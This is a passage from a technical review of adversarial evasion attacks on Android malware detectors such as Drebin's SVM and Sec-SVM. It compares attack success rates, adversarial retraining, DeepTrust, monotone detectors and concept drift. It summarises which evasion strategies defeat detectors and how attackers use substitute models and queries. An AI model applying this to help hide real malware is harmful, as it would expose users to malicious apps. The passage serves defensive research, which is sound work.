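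A stricter count would treat every failed build as detected malware. Under the low-confidence attack, the ordinary SVM would then keep about 560 of its 5,330 detections and Sec-SVM about 805 of its 4,108, or 9% and 14% of all the malicious test apps. Under the high-confidence attack, the figures would be 13% and 18%. Even on this count, Sec-SVM would miss more than four-fifths of the malware, and its small lead comes from bugs that an attacker could fix.

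The random split between training and test apps is unusual for malware research, where test apps are normally newer than the training apps. Pierazzi and colleagues chose it to measure the effect of the attack alone. With newer test apps, they couldn't have told whether malware escaped detection because of the modifications or because malware had changed in the meantime. They also argue that a random split is harder for the attacker, since the detector was trained on similar apps.

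Later results support that argument. McFadden and colleagues tested a different attack on detectors of various ages. Averaged over seven types of detector, the attack succeeded on 70% of malware from the same year as the training data, 79% from one year later, 89% from two years later and 95% from three years later. A random split therefore probably doesn't exaggerate the danger to a detector in service. In the 2020 test, every built app already evaded detection, so newer malware could only have reduced the amount of code the attacker had to add.

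Pierazzi and colleagues used only one random split because running all the configurations took about a month. Using a single split matters little for a success rate of 100% on thousands of apps, but another split might have given somewhat different build rates.

The test's most important assumption is that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues chose this assumption so that the result wouldn't depend on secrecy. An operator who keeps the weights on a private server may also want to know how well an attacker without them would do, which the test doesn't measure.

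### Whether the modified apps still work

Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the modified apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They describe this as a basic check that each app's structure was intact. An app can pass even if it has lost its malicious behaviour, which often runs in the background where a quick check won't detect it.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on 100 malicious apps that the detectors caught, and checked the results more thoroughly. The original attack software built only 4 modified apps against the ordinary SVM and none against Sec-SVM. After the researchers repaired one fault, it built all the modified apps and all of them evaded detection, but none of the sampled apps ran. After they repaired a second fault, all the sampled apps ran.

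To check whether a modified app still behaved like the original, the researchers ran both on a phone for four minutes with the same automatic interactions. They recorded the calls each app made to the operating system and counted the modified app as working if it had no fatal errors and still made the original's calls. They applied the same test to AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack by another group, and to DroidBreaker, an attack of their own that makes small, precise changes.

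| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without fatal errors | Made the same calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original software | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack, so either 64% or 76% of the apps evaded detection and kept working. Both figures are better estimates of the attack's success than 100%.

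The failure of the original software is hard to reconcile with the successful emulator checks of 2020. Scano and colleagues tested on a phone with Android 11, and differences between devices and Android versions may explain some of the discrepancy.

The stricter test can also fail apps that work. Of the four DroidBreaker apps that failed, two had anti-repackaging protection that broke them even when the researchers repackaged them without changes, and the recording software missed some calls in the other two. An attacker can also test modified apps before release and discard those that don't work. A 64% success rate therefore protects an operator much less than it might seem to, although some malware may stop working after every attempted modification.

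### How many features really changed

Scano and colleagues also counted the features that changed, on average, in each successful attack:

| | Ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that Pierazzi and colleagues' software planned | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Changes found in the finished apps | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |
| Changes made by DroidBreaker | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The software of Pierazzi and colleagues accounts for side effects when it chooses a block, but not for those that appear when it inserts the block into the app. There were about 16 of these unplanned changes for the ordinary SVM and 13 for Sec-SVM. The method caused them whichever detector the attacker faced, and they reduced the difference between the detectors from a factor of 2.7 to 1.3. The average of 26.6 for Sec-SVM is also well below the more than 50 reported in 2020, perhaps because Scano and colleagues trained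 on apps from other years and attacked only 100 apps.

DroidBreaker changes features almost individually and can hide features as well as add them. With perfect knowledge, it evaded both detectors every time, using as few changes as the feature-space attack that Demontis and colleagues designed. This partly answers a long-standing doubt about whether a real attacker could make the changes that feature-space tests assume, because it shows that an attacker could make them to these apps.

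The cap worked as intended against DroidBreaker, raising the number of changes needed to hide an app from one to about six. However, software can easily make six changes. Demontis and colleagues had argued that a large number of changes would be difficult to make without breaking the malware or leaving traces, but six is too few for that argument to apply. On average across both detectors, DroidBreaker made the apps 0.17% larger, while the repaired attack of Pierazzi and colleagues made them 24% larger.

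The traces an attack leaves may therefore indicate the attacker's difficulties better than the number of features does. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack altered an average of 914 components per app, including permissions, calls and addresses, compared with 9 for DroidBreaker. A defender might notice that an app has grown by a quarter, but is unlikely to notice growth of a fifth of a percent.

### Attackers who can only submit apps

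An attacker who doesn't know the weights may still be able to submit modified apps to the detector and see the results. How much this helps depends on whether the detector returns a score or only a malware or benign label, and on how many queries it allows.

EvadeDroid (Bostani and Moonsamy, 2021) and AdvDroidZero (Ji et al., 2023) are attacks that require no knowledge of the detector's features, weights or training data. EvadeDroid adds randomly chosen benign code and keeps the additions that help, and it can work with only the detector's labels. AdvDroidZero chooses each change according to how earlier ones affected the detector's confidence.

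McFadden and colleagues compared these with REPLICANT, their own attack, which they also used to retrain detectors. REPLICANT practises on a substitute model until it has learned which changes to make and when to submit an app. The comparison put every attacker under the same restrictions:

- The detector returned only labels, and the attacker had 20 queries per app.
- Attacks that needed scores or weights had to take them from a substitute model.
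- The attacker could only add benign code.

In the figures below, the substitute is of the same type as the detector and was trained on a separate half of the data. The random attacker adds code and submits apps at random. The weight-ranking attacker follows Pierazzi and colleagues' strategy, using the substitute's weights.

| Attacker | Success against ordinary SVM | Success against Sec-SVM | Difference |
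|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 73.5% | 53.6% | 19.9 points |
| Random | 74.2% | 54.3% | 19.9 points |
| EvadeDroid | 84.0% | 73.5% | 10.5 points |
| Weight ranking | 99.1% | 98.7% | 0.4 points |
| REPLICANT | 99.1% | 98.2% | 0.9 points |

The cap slowed attackers who had little idea which changes would help, but hardly affected those who knew. The differences for weight ranking and REPLICANT are within the margins of error, about 1 to 1.5 points for each figure.

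An invented example shows why guidance matters. Suppose a capped detector gives an app a score of 1.5. The average block of benign code lowers the score by 0.05, because most blocks add few new features or also bring in suspicious ones, but the best blocks lower it by 0.8. Adding 20 random blocks lowers the score by about 1.0, which isn't enough to evade detection, while an attacker who can recognise the best blocks needs only two. Without a cap, an attacker choosing at random would have a fair chance of picking a block with a benign feature heavy enough to evade detection by itself.

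The limit on queries may also have contributed. In this test, AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid submitted the app after every change, so they could make at most 20 changes in 20 queries, and a detector that required more changes also required more queries. REPLICANT could make several changes before each query. But the random attacker could too, and the cap slowed it just as much as it slowed AdvDroidZero.

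### How far the pattern holds

The pattern depends on how well an attack chooses its changes, not on whether it uses machine learning. McFadden and colleagues adapted five other learned attacks from research on Windows malware. The two strongest succeeded on 98.6% and 98.0% of the malware against the ordinary SVM, and on 95.1% and 94.1% against Sec-SVM. The three weaker ones succeeded on 71% to 77% against the ordinary SVM, and the cap reduced their success by 12 to 26 points.

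The pattern also held when the researchers counted an app as malicious only if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it, instead of two. The random attacker's success rate fell from 91.0% against the ordinary SVM to 74.5% against Sec-SVM, while weight ranking and REPLICANT succeeded every time against both.

Against REPLICANT, 0.9% of the malware stayed detected under the ordinary SVM and 1.8% under Sec-SVM. Against the random attacker, the shares were 25.8% and 45.7%. In relative terms, the cap roughly doubled the share that stayed detected against both attackers, although the margins of error for REPLICANT are too wide to be sure. In practice, the number of apps matters more. Out of 1,000 malicious apps, the cap keeps about 9 more detected against REPLICANT and about 200 more against the random attacker.

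McFadden and colleagues calculated each block's effect on the features in advance and used these effects to simulate the attacks, without building and running each modified app. In calculating the rates, they therefore assumed that every combination of blocks gives a working app, but the results of Scano and colleagues suggest that many would not. The rates are also averages over three feature sets, including Drebin's.

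The test used only malware that all seven types of detector had caught. The comparison between the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM is therefore fair, because both were tested on the same apps. But this selection excludes borderline malware, which is probably easier to hide, and any malware that Sec-SVM missed because of the cap.

AdvDroidZero was also at a disadvantage. It worked badly with the full collection of benign code, so the researchers gave it a smaller set of 662 changes, as in its original design. When they limited REPLICANT to the same set in a smaller test, its average success rate across the seven detectors fell from 95.5% to 76.6%. AdvDroidZero reached 51.8% in that test, so the smaller set explains only part of the gap between the two attacks.

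### How much the attacker's substitute matters

The strong attackers' success depends on a good substitute. McFadden and colleagues tested REPLICANT with substitutes that differed from the detector in various ways. These figures are averages over all seven types of detector, so they are only a rough guide to Sec-SVM:

| How the substitute differed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Separate training apps only | 96.6% |
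| Training apps from a different year | 96.6% |
| A different type of model | 87.4% |
| A different set of features | 78.8% |
| All of these | 73.0% |

Demontis and colleagues recommended varying the training data to make the weights harder to learn. The first two rows suggest this does little, at least when both sides draw their apps from the same market, as they did here. Using features unknown to the attacker made much more difference. Drebin's features have been public since 2014, so a designer who uses them unchanged gives up that advantage.

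Attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker prepared each app on the substitute and submitted it without adjusting it to the detector's output. The success rate averaged 59.4% with the closest substitutes and 43.3% over all combinations. Feedback from the detector therefore helps the attacker, even when it consists only of labels.

### Conflicting results from other tests

Bostani and Moonsamy report that in their original experiments on 1,000 malicious apps, EvadeDroid evaded Drebin 89% of the time and Sec-SVM 85%. Sec-SVM was also harder to evade than Drebin in the 2026 comparison, where the gap was more than twice as large. Across the five detectors they tested, successful attacks took between 1 and 9 queries. EvadeDroid succeeded most often against a detector that models sequences of calls (95%) and least often against one based on short runs of program instructions (80%). The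 latter was therefore harder to evade than Sec-SVM, even though Sec-SVM was designed to resist evasion.

For AdvDroidZero, Ji and co-authors report that it is effective against a range of mainstream detectors. Scano and colleagues later ran the original software against both Drebin and Sec-SVM, along with the version of DroidBreaker that can only query. They used 100 malicious apps from each of two collections:

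| Attack and test apps | Queries | Success against Drebin | Success against Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero, apps from 2018 | 10 | 65% | 76% |
| | 40 | 84% | 89% |
| AdvDroidZero, apps from 2020–2022 | 10 | 10% | 15% |
| | 40 | 31% | 33% |
| DroidBreaker, apps from 2018 | 10 | 94% | 96% |
| | 40 | 94% | 96% |
| DroidBreaker, apps from 2020–2022 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| | 40 | 96% | 95% |

Here Sec-SVM was no harder to evade than Drebin, even for AdvDroidZero, whose success rate the cap had cut by 20 points in McFadden and colleagues' test. Each figure is based on only 100 apps, so a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that the cap made evasion easier. But a 20-point benefit should have been visible, and there is no sign of one.

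The most likely reason for the disagreement is that only one of the tests gave the attacker the detector's scores. In Scano and colleagues' test, the detector returned its score, so AdvDroidZero could measure directly how much each change helped. McFadden and colleagues' detectors returned only labels, so AdvDroidZero had to rely on the substitute's scores, and it did no better than random choice. Bostani and Moonsamy had already described it as ineffective when the detector returns only labels. If this explanation is right, the cap's advantage disappeared in Scano and colleagues' test because the detector's scores guided the attack better.

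The two groups also trained their detectors on different numbers of features. Scano and colleagues used the full Drebin set for the query attacks, while McFadden and colleagues used 10,000 features for their Drebin-based detectors. A larger set gives an attacker more benign features to add, which could offset the smaller effect of each one. Separating the effects of these conditions would require a test that changed only one at a time.

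The raw rates also count apps that no longer work. Scano and colleagues estimate the success rate for working apps by multiplying the raw rate by the share that passed their behaviour test. At 40 queries, this reduces AdvDroidZero's success on the 2018 apps to 48% against Drebin and 51% against Sec-SVM. On the newer apps it falls to 18% and 19%. DroidBreaker's success stays between 86% and 88% in all four cases, because most of its apps still work.

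### What an operator can withhold

An operator can make queries less useful by returning only labels and by limiting how many modified versions of an app a user can submit. Both measures should make the cap more effective, since it works best against attackers who don't know which changes to make. They are much less effective against an attacker with a good substitute. REPLICANT averaged only 3.6 queries per app when its substitute matched the detector, so a limit of 20 would rarely have stopped it.

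Neither measure works for a detector that runs on the phone, which is how Arp and colleagues intended Drebin to run. The phone needs a copy of the weights to compute a score, so an attacker who owns a phone can run the detector as often as they like and may be able to read the weights directly. It is therefore realistic to assume that attackers of such a detector have perfect knowledge, and the operator should judge Sec-SVM by its results against them.

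## Adding adversarial training and comparing other defences

Sec-SVM rarely stops an attacker who knows its weights, so a designer who expects such attackers needs another defence, either alongside the cap or instead of it. McFadden and colleagues describe adversarial training as one of the few defences that have worked consistently in experiments. It is a loop of attack and retraining:

1. Train the detector.
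2. Attack it with modified versions of the training malware, and keep those that escape.
3. Add them to the training data, labelled as malware.
4. Retrain, and return to step 2 until the attack finds nothing new or a fixed number of rounds is over.

In mathematical terms, the designer looks for the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ max over x′ in Δ(xᵢ) of the loss on x′

where Δ(xᵢ) is the set of versions of app i that an attacker could make. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move and the outer minimum is the designer's reply. The loop only approximates the maximum, because it uses whatever the attack in step 2 happens to find. A weak attack therefore gives a weak defence.

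### How retraining changes the weights

The trojan in the first section scored 0.93, and adding one feature with a weight of −1.00 lowered its score to −0.07. Suppose the designer adds this modified trojan to the training data. Its hinge loss is 1.07. With C = 1 and a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the weight penalty, one training step raises the bias and the weight of every feature in the app by 0.1:

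| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Call that sends texts | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| Permission to send texts | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Telephony hardware | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Use of the vibration permission | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| Feature the attacker added | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Bias | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| **Score** | **−0.07** | **0.53** |

Training on benign apps lowers the bias again, along with the weights of the features those apps contain. If the added feature is about as common in the modified malware as in benign apps, its weight ends up near zero, and adding it no longer helps the attacker.

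A cap limits a feature's weight before anyone has used the feature in an attack, but it just as tightly limits the weight of a permission that no trojan could give up. With adversarial training, the classifier learns from the training attack which features an attacker can change, so the permission can keep a large weight. However, a feature that the training attack never uses also keeps any large negative weight it has.

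### Retraining Sec-SVM on two attacks

McFadden and colleagues ran 15 rounds of the loop on seven types of detector, using 10,000 Drebin features, once with each of two attacks. The first was the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which always adds the block of benign code that lowers the detector's score most. The second was REPLICANT, their own learned attack. Both attackers had perfect knowledge and unlimited queries.

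In each round, a new REPLICANT attacker learned to evade the current detector, and the researchers kept every successful version it produced during training. New ones became scarce as the detectors improved, so the researchers doubled the attacker's training time every five rounds. In a smaller trial of this schedule, the number of new versions fell from 16,209 in the first round to 541 in the tenth, then rose to 3,444 in the eleventh. Without the extra training time, the eleventh round produced 88.

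The researchers then attacked the retrained detectors using malware from the two years after the training data. The success rates cover only malware that the detectors caught before it was modified.

| Detector | Retrained on | First-month F1 | Greedy attack succeeds | REPLICANT succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | Greedy attack | 80.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Sec-SVM | Greedy attack | 68.3% | 49.3% | 48.4% |
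| Ordinary SVM | REPLICANT | 73.7% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Sec-SVM | REPLICANT | 60.8% | 9.3% | 8.9% |

Retraining the ordinary SVM on the greedy attack did not protect it even against that attack. McFadden and colleagues point out that the attack concentrates on a small part of what an attacker can add. Each round of retraining therefore covers only a few of the 3,143 available blocks of code, and the ordinary SVM can keep large negative weights on features in the others. In Sec-SVM, the cap on weights weakens those other blocks too, which is probably why about half the malware was still detected.

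REPLICANT tries many different additions while it learns, so retraining on its results covers much more of what an attacker could do. After this retraining, the cap made almost no difference. The two detectors differed by 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The cap also lowered first-month F1 by more after retraining. The drop was 3 points without retraining, 12.4 points after retraining on the greedy attack and 12.9 points after retraining on REPLICANT. Retraining makes benign features less useful as evidence, so a detector has to rely more on suspicious ones, but the cap limits how much weight the best of those can have. Poor convergence may also have contributed, since the retrained Sec-SVM's results were much less consistent. The margins of error on its F1 were above 3 points, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary SVM.

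The attack success rates exclude malware that a detector misses without an attack. If 90% of alarms were correct, F1 scores of 73.7% and 60.8% would mean that the ordinary SVM detected 62% of malware and Sec-SVM 46%. Out of 1,000 malicious apps, the ordinary SVM would then still detect roughly 560 under REPLICANT's attack, and Sec-SVM roughly 420. A designer who can retrain on a strong learned attack therefore has little reason to add the weight cap, although the retrained Sec-SVM was more accurate over three years than the retrained ordinary SVM. The cap is much more useful when only the greedy attack is available for retraining.

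McFadden and colleagues kept the weight limits at ±0.5 throughout. Looser limits might suit a retrained detector better, so a designer who combines the two defences should tune the limits again after retraining.

### Choosing the attack to train on

A detector can look safe if the designer tests it only with the attack used in training. McFadden and colleagues also retrained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the greedy attack. The greedy attack then succeeded 7.8% of the time, but the REPLICANT attack still succeeded 77.4%. Retraining on REPLICANT protected against both attacks, with success rates of 3.7% and 1.9%.

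Waiting for modified malware to appear among new apps is a poor substitute for attacking the detector in advance. Herzog and colleagues simulated a greedy attacker who modified all new malware, while each detector learned from 400 newly labelled apps a month. The attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 85.8% against Sec-SVM and stayed at 100% against the ordinary SVM. The cap on weights helped a little here too, but Sec-SVM's F1 was 5.5%, too low for the detector to be useful.

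### Modifications missing from training

Attackers can copy code from benign apps that the designer has never examined. To test this, McFadden and colleagues gave the training attack only half of the code blocks. When the test attacker had the same half, REPLICANT succeeded on an average of 8.7% of malware across the seven detectors. The researchers then gave the attacker the remaining blocks in stages, and the average rose to 91.3% with the full set. For detectors retrained on the greedy attack, REPLICANT's success rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

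Retraining had changed the weights of features in the familiar blocks, but features found only in the new blocks could still have large negative weights. A cap limits those too. This is the best argument for combining the two defences, but it is untested because the published averages don't show Sec-SVM's results separately. Sec-SVM's results without retraining suggest that the cap would add little protection against an attacker who knows the weights.

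McFadden and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has to continue for as long as attackers find new modifications. The designer therefore has to regularly collect code from new benign apps and repeat the loop. The designer should also estimate robustness using an attack that includes some blocks kept out of training, since a test with only familiar blocks can be wrong by more than 80 points.

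### Retraining on feature vectors or on real apps

Feature-space attacks only edit 0s and 1s, which takes much less work than building modified apps. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) tested whether retraining on feature-space attacks alone protects against real modified apps. They retrained Drebin's ordinary SVM on two such attacks. One searches for changes that lower the score while penalising large modifications, and the other changes features at random. For comparison, they also retrained the SVM on real apps modified by the attack they were testing.

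Each problem-space attack used 40 malicious apps for retraining and 100 others for testing. The attackers knew Drebin's features but not its weights. The table shows the share of modified apps that the SVM detected:

| What the attack disguises | Before retraining | Retrained on searched changes | Retrained on random changes | Retrained on real apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some API calls and addresses | 65% | 80% | 69% | 90% |
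| Text in the code | 80% | 78% | 85% | 92% |
| All permission requests | 42% | 53% | 55% | 88% |
| Some permission requests | 47% | 59% | 53% | 84% |

The last column shows the best case for the SVM, because the training and test apps went through the same attack. With 100 test apps, differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps of 25 points or more for permission requests are too large to be due to chance. Across all the detectors Berger and colleagues tested, the gap between the two kinds of retraining reached 96%. In a neural network with Drebin's features, retraining on searched changes lowered detection of apps with disguised permissions from 61% to 50%.

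Berger and colleagues blame the feature-space attacks, which could change any feature, even in ways that a working app would not allow. Much of the retraining may therefore have taught the detector to resist feature vectors that no real app would have. Retraining on real apps seemed to do little harm to detection on unmodified apps, where the area under the ROC curve stayed above 99%. However, that area can stay high even when detection drops at low false positive rates.

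The permission results also show a gap in the usual assumption, made by Demontis and colleagues, that attackers cannot remove manifest features. Here an attack hid permission requests from Drebin by changing how the manifest declared them. Before leaving permission weights without an upper limit, a designer should check that the feature extractor recognises every form of declaration.

McFadden and colleagues' experiment suggests a practical compromise. They retrained on feature vectors, but changed the vectors only in ways that real blocks of code would. The designer still has to build a sample of the modified apps to check that they work.

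### The ELSA benchmark and DeepTrust

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) set up the Robust Android Malware Detection benchmark so that researchers could compare detectors on the same apps and attacks. It supplied the rules for the 2025 competition mentioned earlier, which had three tracks:

| Track | What entrants faced | How the organisers ranked them |
|---|---|---|
| Feature space | Changes to Drebin feature vectors | Detection after up to 100 changes |
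| Problem space | Modified apps, with up to 100 features changed | Detection of the modified apps |
| Change over time | Unmodified apps from four later periods | F1 across the periods |

The feature-space track broke ties by comparing detection after 50 changes, then after 25, then with none. The 1% limit on false positives applied to both attack tracks. In the problem-space track, entrants could extract their own features instead of using Drebin's, and the attacker knew neither the model nor its features.

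Sec-SVM and the ordinary SVM were baselines in the competition. DeepTrust, entered by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, won the feature-space track. Its developers also report a score for the problem-space track, though it was not an official entrant there. C-PCT, a neural network that learns from apps in stages, did best among the official entrants in the problem-space track.

| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 feature changes | 100 feature changes | Modified apps |
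|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Ordinary SVM | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

Sec-SVM detected the second-most malware after 100 feature changes, but DeepTrust detected almost four times as much. The difference was even larger on modified apps, where DeepTrust's detection rate fell by less than one percentage point.

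DeepTrust consists of two neural networks that went through different adversarial training, one strong and one weaker. It classifies an app in up to three steps:

1. If the strong network's output is at least 0.78, the app is malware.
2. Otherwise, if the weaker network's output is at least 0.5, the app is malware. If it is lower, a separate anomaly detector determines whether to accept the weaker network's verdict that the app is benign.
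3. If not, the strong network makes the decision after all, this time with a threshold of 0.5.

An attacker therefore usually has to evade both networks. The attacker also can't tell which network produced the score, so a change that seemed to help may stop helping when the other network scores the app. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this works best when the networks represent apps differently.

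Their tests only partly support the idea. Combining an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one in this way raised detection after 25 changes from 31.4%, for the adversarially trained network alone, to 40.1%. But false positives also rose, from 1.1% to 1.7%, and after 100 changes detection was almost the same, at 10.6% and 10.0%. Some of the improvement probably came from flagging more apps overall, both malicious and benign.

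DeepTrust is also hard to compare with Sec-SVM because it flagged more than twice as many benign apps. DeepTrust's weaker network allows a fairer comparison, because by itself it had the same false positive rate as Sec-SVM and caught almost the same share of unmodified malware. That network caught 17.0% of malware after 25 changes and 4.3% after 100, so at that false positive rate, Sec-SVM's simple cap on weights made it about as robust as this version of adversarial training made the network.

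The feature-space attack also relied on the detector's scores, which are harder to follow when the output switches between networks. A different attack might find changes that this one missed, and DeepTrust's exact worst case, unlike Sec-SVM's, has no simple calculation. The 19.9% is therefore a less certain measure of DeepTrust's robustness.

DeepTrust's result on modified apps seems to contradict Berger and colleagues' finding, because its networks also trained only on feature vectors. But its training attack did not remove features that a working app needs, and it could change up to 100 features at a time. Those more realistic changes may be why the protection carried over to real apps. The result comes from a single attack, so it doesn't show how DeepTrust would handle the kind of unfamiliar code that defeated McFadden and colleagues' retrained detectors.

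### Monotone detectors

In a monotone detector, adding features can never lower an app's score, so the designer doesn't have to predict which code an attacker will add. The simplest example is the linear detector described earlier, which has no negative weights. Herzog and colleagues found that requiring monotonicity reduced the F1 score by 22.8% for the linear detector, 37.2% for a tree-based detector and 64.9% for a neural network, relative to the unrestricted versions. Their own monotone detector, MalSets, lost 20.2%, but its F1 of 38.4% was about 8 points above the ordinary SVM's and 12 points above Sec-SVM's. MalSets converts each string in an app into 200 numbers, keeps the largest value in each position and combines these using weights that are never negative. It can use strings that first appeared after training, which Drebin's fixed list of features leaves out. None of the five attacks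 tested evaded it, including a greedy attack with perfect knowledge. However, all five only added features, so the result doesn't cover attackers who hide suspicious ones.

### Choosing a defence

Ordinary, capped, retrained and non-negative linear detectors all compute a weighted sum, so they run equally fast with the same features. They differ more in how easy they are to explain. A cap makes explanations longer, while explanations of a non-negative detector need to include only suspicious features.

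DeepTrust and MalSets need more computing power. If DeepTrust used all 1,461,078 features, the first layer of each network would have about 374 million weights and take up 1.5 gigabytes, which is impractical on many phones. MalSets must encode every string in an app. Herzog and colleagues used a large commercial text encoder, but a simple method based on short runs of characters worked just as well in the version without the monotone restriction, so a smaller MalSets may be possible.

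The studies used different apps and attacks, so the choices below are starting points for the designer's own tests. Anyone who can copy the detector from a phone may learn its weights, so Sec-SVM is listed only as an option for servers.

| Expected attacker | Speed and explanations | False positives tolerated | Defence to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not target this detector | Phone or server; short explanations | Well under 1% | Ordinary SVM |
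| Gets only labels and has no good copy of the detector | Fast server check; long explanations acceptable | Under 1% | Sec-SVM |
| Knows the weights and adds code that the designer can also collect | Phone or server; explanations by feature | Some increase after retraining | Ordinary SVM retrained on a learned attack |
| Knows the weights and adds unfamiliar code | Phone; explanations by feature | More than for an ordinary SVM, or more missed malware | Linear detector without negative weights |
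| Knows the weights and adds unfamiliar code | Server with time to encode text | Some increase over an unrestricted model | MalSets |
| Can query scores but not see inside the model | Server with enough memory; no explanations by feature | Up to 1% | DeepTrust |
| Hides suspicious features | Phone or server; explanations by feature | Some increase after retraining | SVM retrained on real apps with those changes, with low upper limits on removable features |

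## Keeping the detector accurate as apps change

A detector becomes less accurate as apps get newer than the ones it was trained on. McFadden and colleagues trained seven types of detector on apps from 2021, using three feature sets. On average, the detectors missed 36% of the malware among other apps from 2021, 64% among apps from 2022, 87% for 2023 and 95% for 2024.

Detectors lose accuracy over time because of concept drift, the gradual change in both benign apps and malware. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on detecting malware under drift, explains that benign apps change as developers add new functions, while malware authors adapt their apps to look more like benign ones. A linear detector's weights stay the same while the features they apply to become more or less common.

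Drift mostly shows up as missed malware. In *LAMDA* (2025), a drift benchmark, a linear SVM missed 4% of the malware from its training period, 58% from a somewhat later period and 68% from a much later one. Its false positive rates for those periods were 2.7%, 4.1% and 1.3%. An operator who learns of problems only from complaints about false alarms could easily overlook the decline.

### Why random splits hide drift

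A random split puts apps from every period into both the training and test sets. Malware comes in families of closely related apps, so the training set probably contains a relative of almost every malicious test app. Once deployed, the detector also has to classify apps from families that didn't exist when it was trained.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared random splits with time-ordered ones on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. Drebin's SVM had an F1 score of 91% with random splits, but 58% when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from the next two years. Demontis and colleagues and Pierazzi and colleagues also used random splits when they reported high detection rates for unmodified malware, so those rates are little evidence of how long a detector stays useful.

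If the benign apps and the malware come from different periods, a detector can score well by recognising an app's age, for instance from calls that older versions of Android lacked. This can happen even when all the training apps are older than the test apps. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require both classes to cover the same months. They also require the test set to have a realistic share of malware.

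### Summarising accuracy over time

Pendlebury and colleagues calculate F1 separately for each month and summarise the results as the area under the curve, which they call AUT, for area under time. With F₁ to F_N as the scores for N months,

AUT = [(F₁ + F₂)/2 + (F₂ + F₃)/2 + … + (F_N−1 + F_N)/2] / (N − 1)

This is close to a plain average, except that the first and last months count half as much as the others. Here are two invented detectors:

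| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 48.3% |
| Detector B | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 52.5% |

For detector A, the calculation is (65 + 45 + 35) / 3 = 48.3. Detector B has the higher AUT, but an operator who retrains every month should choose A, because only the first month matters. AUT also weights every month equally, so a month with few apps can distort it.

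### SVM-CB: capping the features that drift

Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that linear SVMs may age badly because they rely too much on a few features, which can become obsolete. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, tried to find those features and limit their weights. They call the resulting classifier SVM-CB, for "custom bounds".

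Their method starts from the average score of malware, which is the sum of each feature's weight times the share of malware that has the feature, plus b. If the weights are fixed, the average can change only because the shares do. Each feature j therefore contributes

δⱼ = wⱼ × mⱼ

to the monthly change in the average score. Here mⱼ is the slope of the straight line that best fits the feature's monthly share. Angioni and colleagues call δⱼ the feature's T-stability, short for temporal stability. A large negative value means that the feature is making malware look more benign over time, which can happen in two ways:

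| Feature | Weight | Monthly change in share of malware | T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address of Google's home page | −0.437 | +0.049 | −0.021 |
| Intent filter for the user unlocking the phone | 0.803 | −0.026 | −0.021 |

The classifier treats the address as evidence that an app is benign and the intent filter as evidence of malware, but over time malware contained the address more often and the intent filter less often.

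To train SVM-CB, the designer:

1. trains an ordinary SVM and calculates every feature's T-stability from the dated training malware;
2. selects the 100 features with the most negative values;
3. trains a new detector by gradient descent, moving the weights of those 100 features back within ±r after each step.

The other weights have no limit. Angioni and colleagues limited 100 weights because roughly that many features accounted for most of the decline, and they tried r = 0.8 and r = 0.2. They used the same apps as Pendlebury and colleagues, with 465,608 features, and again trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

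| Detector | Malware detected in the first month | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 76.4% | 28.8% in month 16, 45.3% in month 21 |
| SVM-CB, r = 0.8 | 69.4% | 43.2% in month 22 |
| SVM-CB, r = 0.2 | Under 70% | Mostly 50–60%, then 35.8% in month 22 |

SVM-CB performed worse than the ordinary SVM at first, but its performance declined more slowly. It overtook the ordinary SVM after about ten months, as measured by the area under the ROC curve at false positive rates up to 5%.

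The limits may not explain all of this, because SVM-CB also leaves out the ordinary SVM's penalty on squared weights. Of the 20 unstable features that Angioni and colleagues list, only two had weights above 0.8 in the ordinary SVM, so the looser limit would have changed few of them directly. Yet the version with that limit also started 7 points lower. Training the same code without any limits would give a fairer comparison. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the limits by rule of thumb and that the unstable features might differ in another collection of apps.

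### Whether a cap slows the decline

SVM-CB's advantage did not appear in the change-over-time track of the 2025 competition that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues entered. The ordinary SVM had the highest AUT, 79.3%, followed by DeepTrust with 78.2%, Sec-SVM with 77.1% and the two versions of SVM-CB with about 76%. A version of Drebin with a reduced feature list scored 68.7%, so feature selection may reduce performance more on later apps than on apps from the training period.

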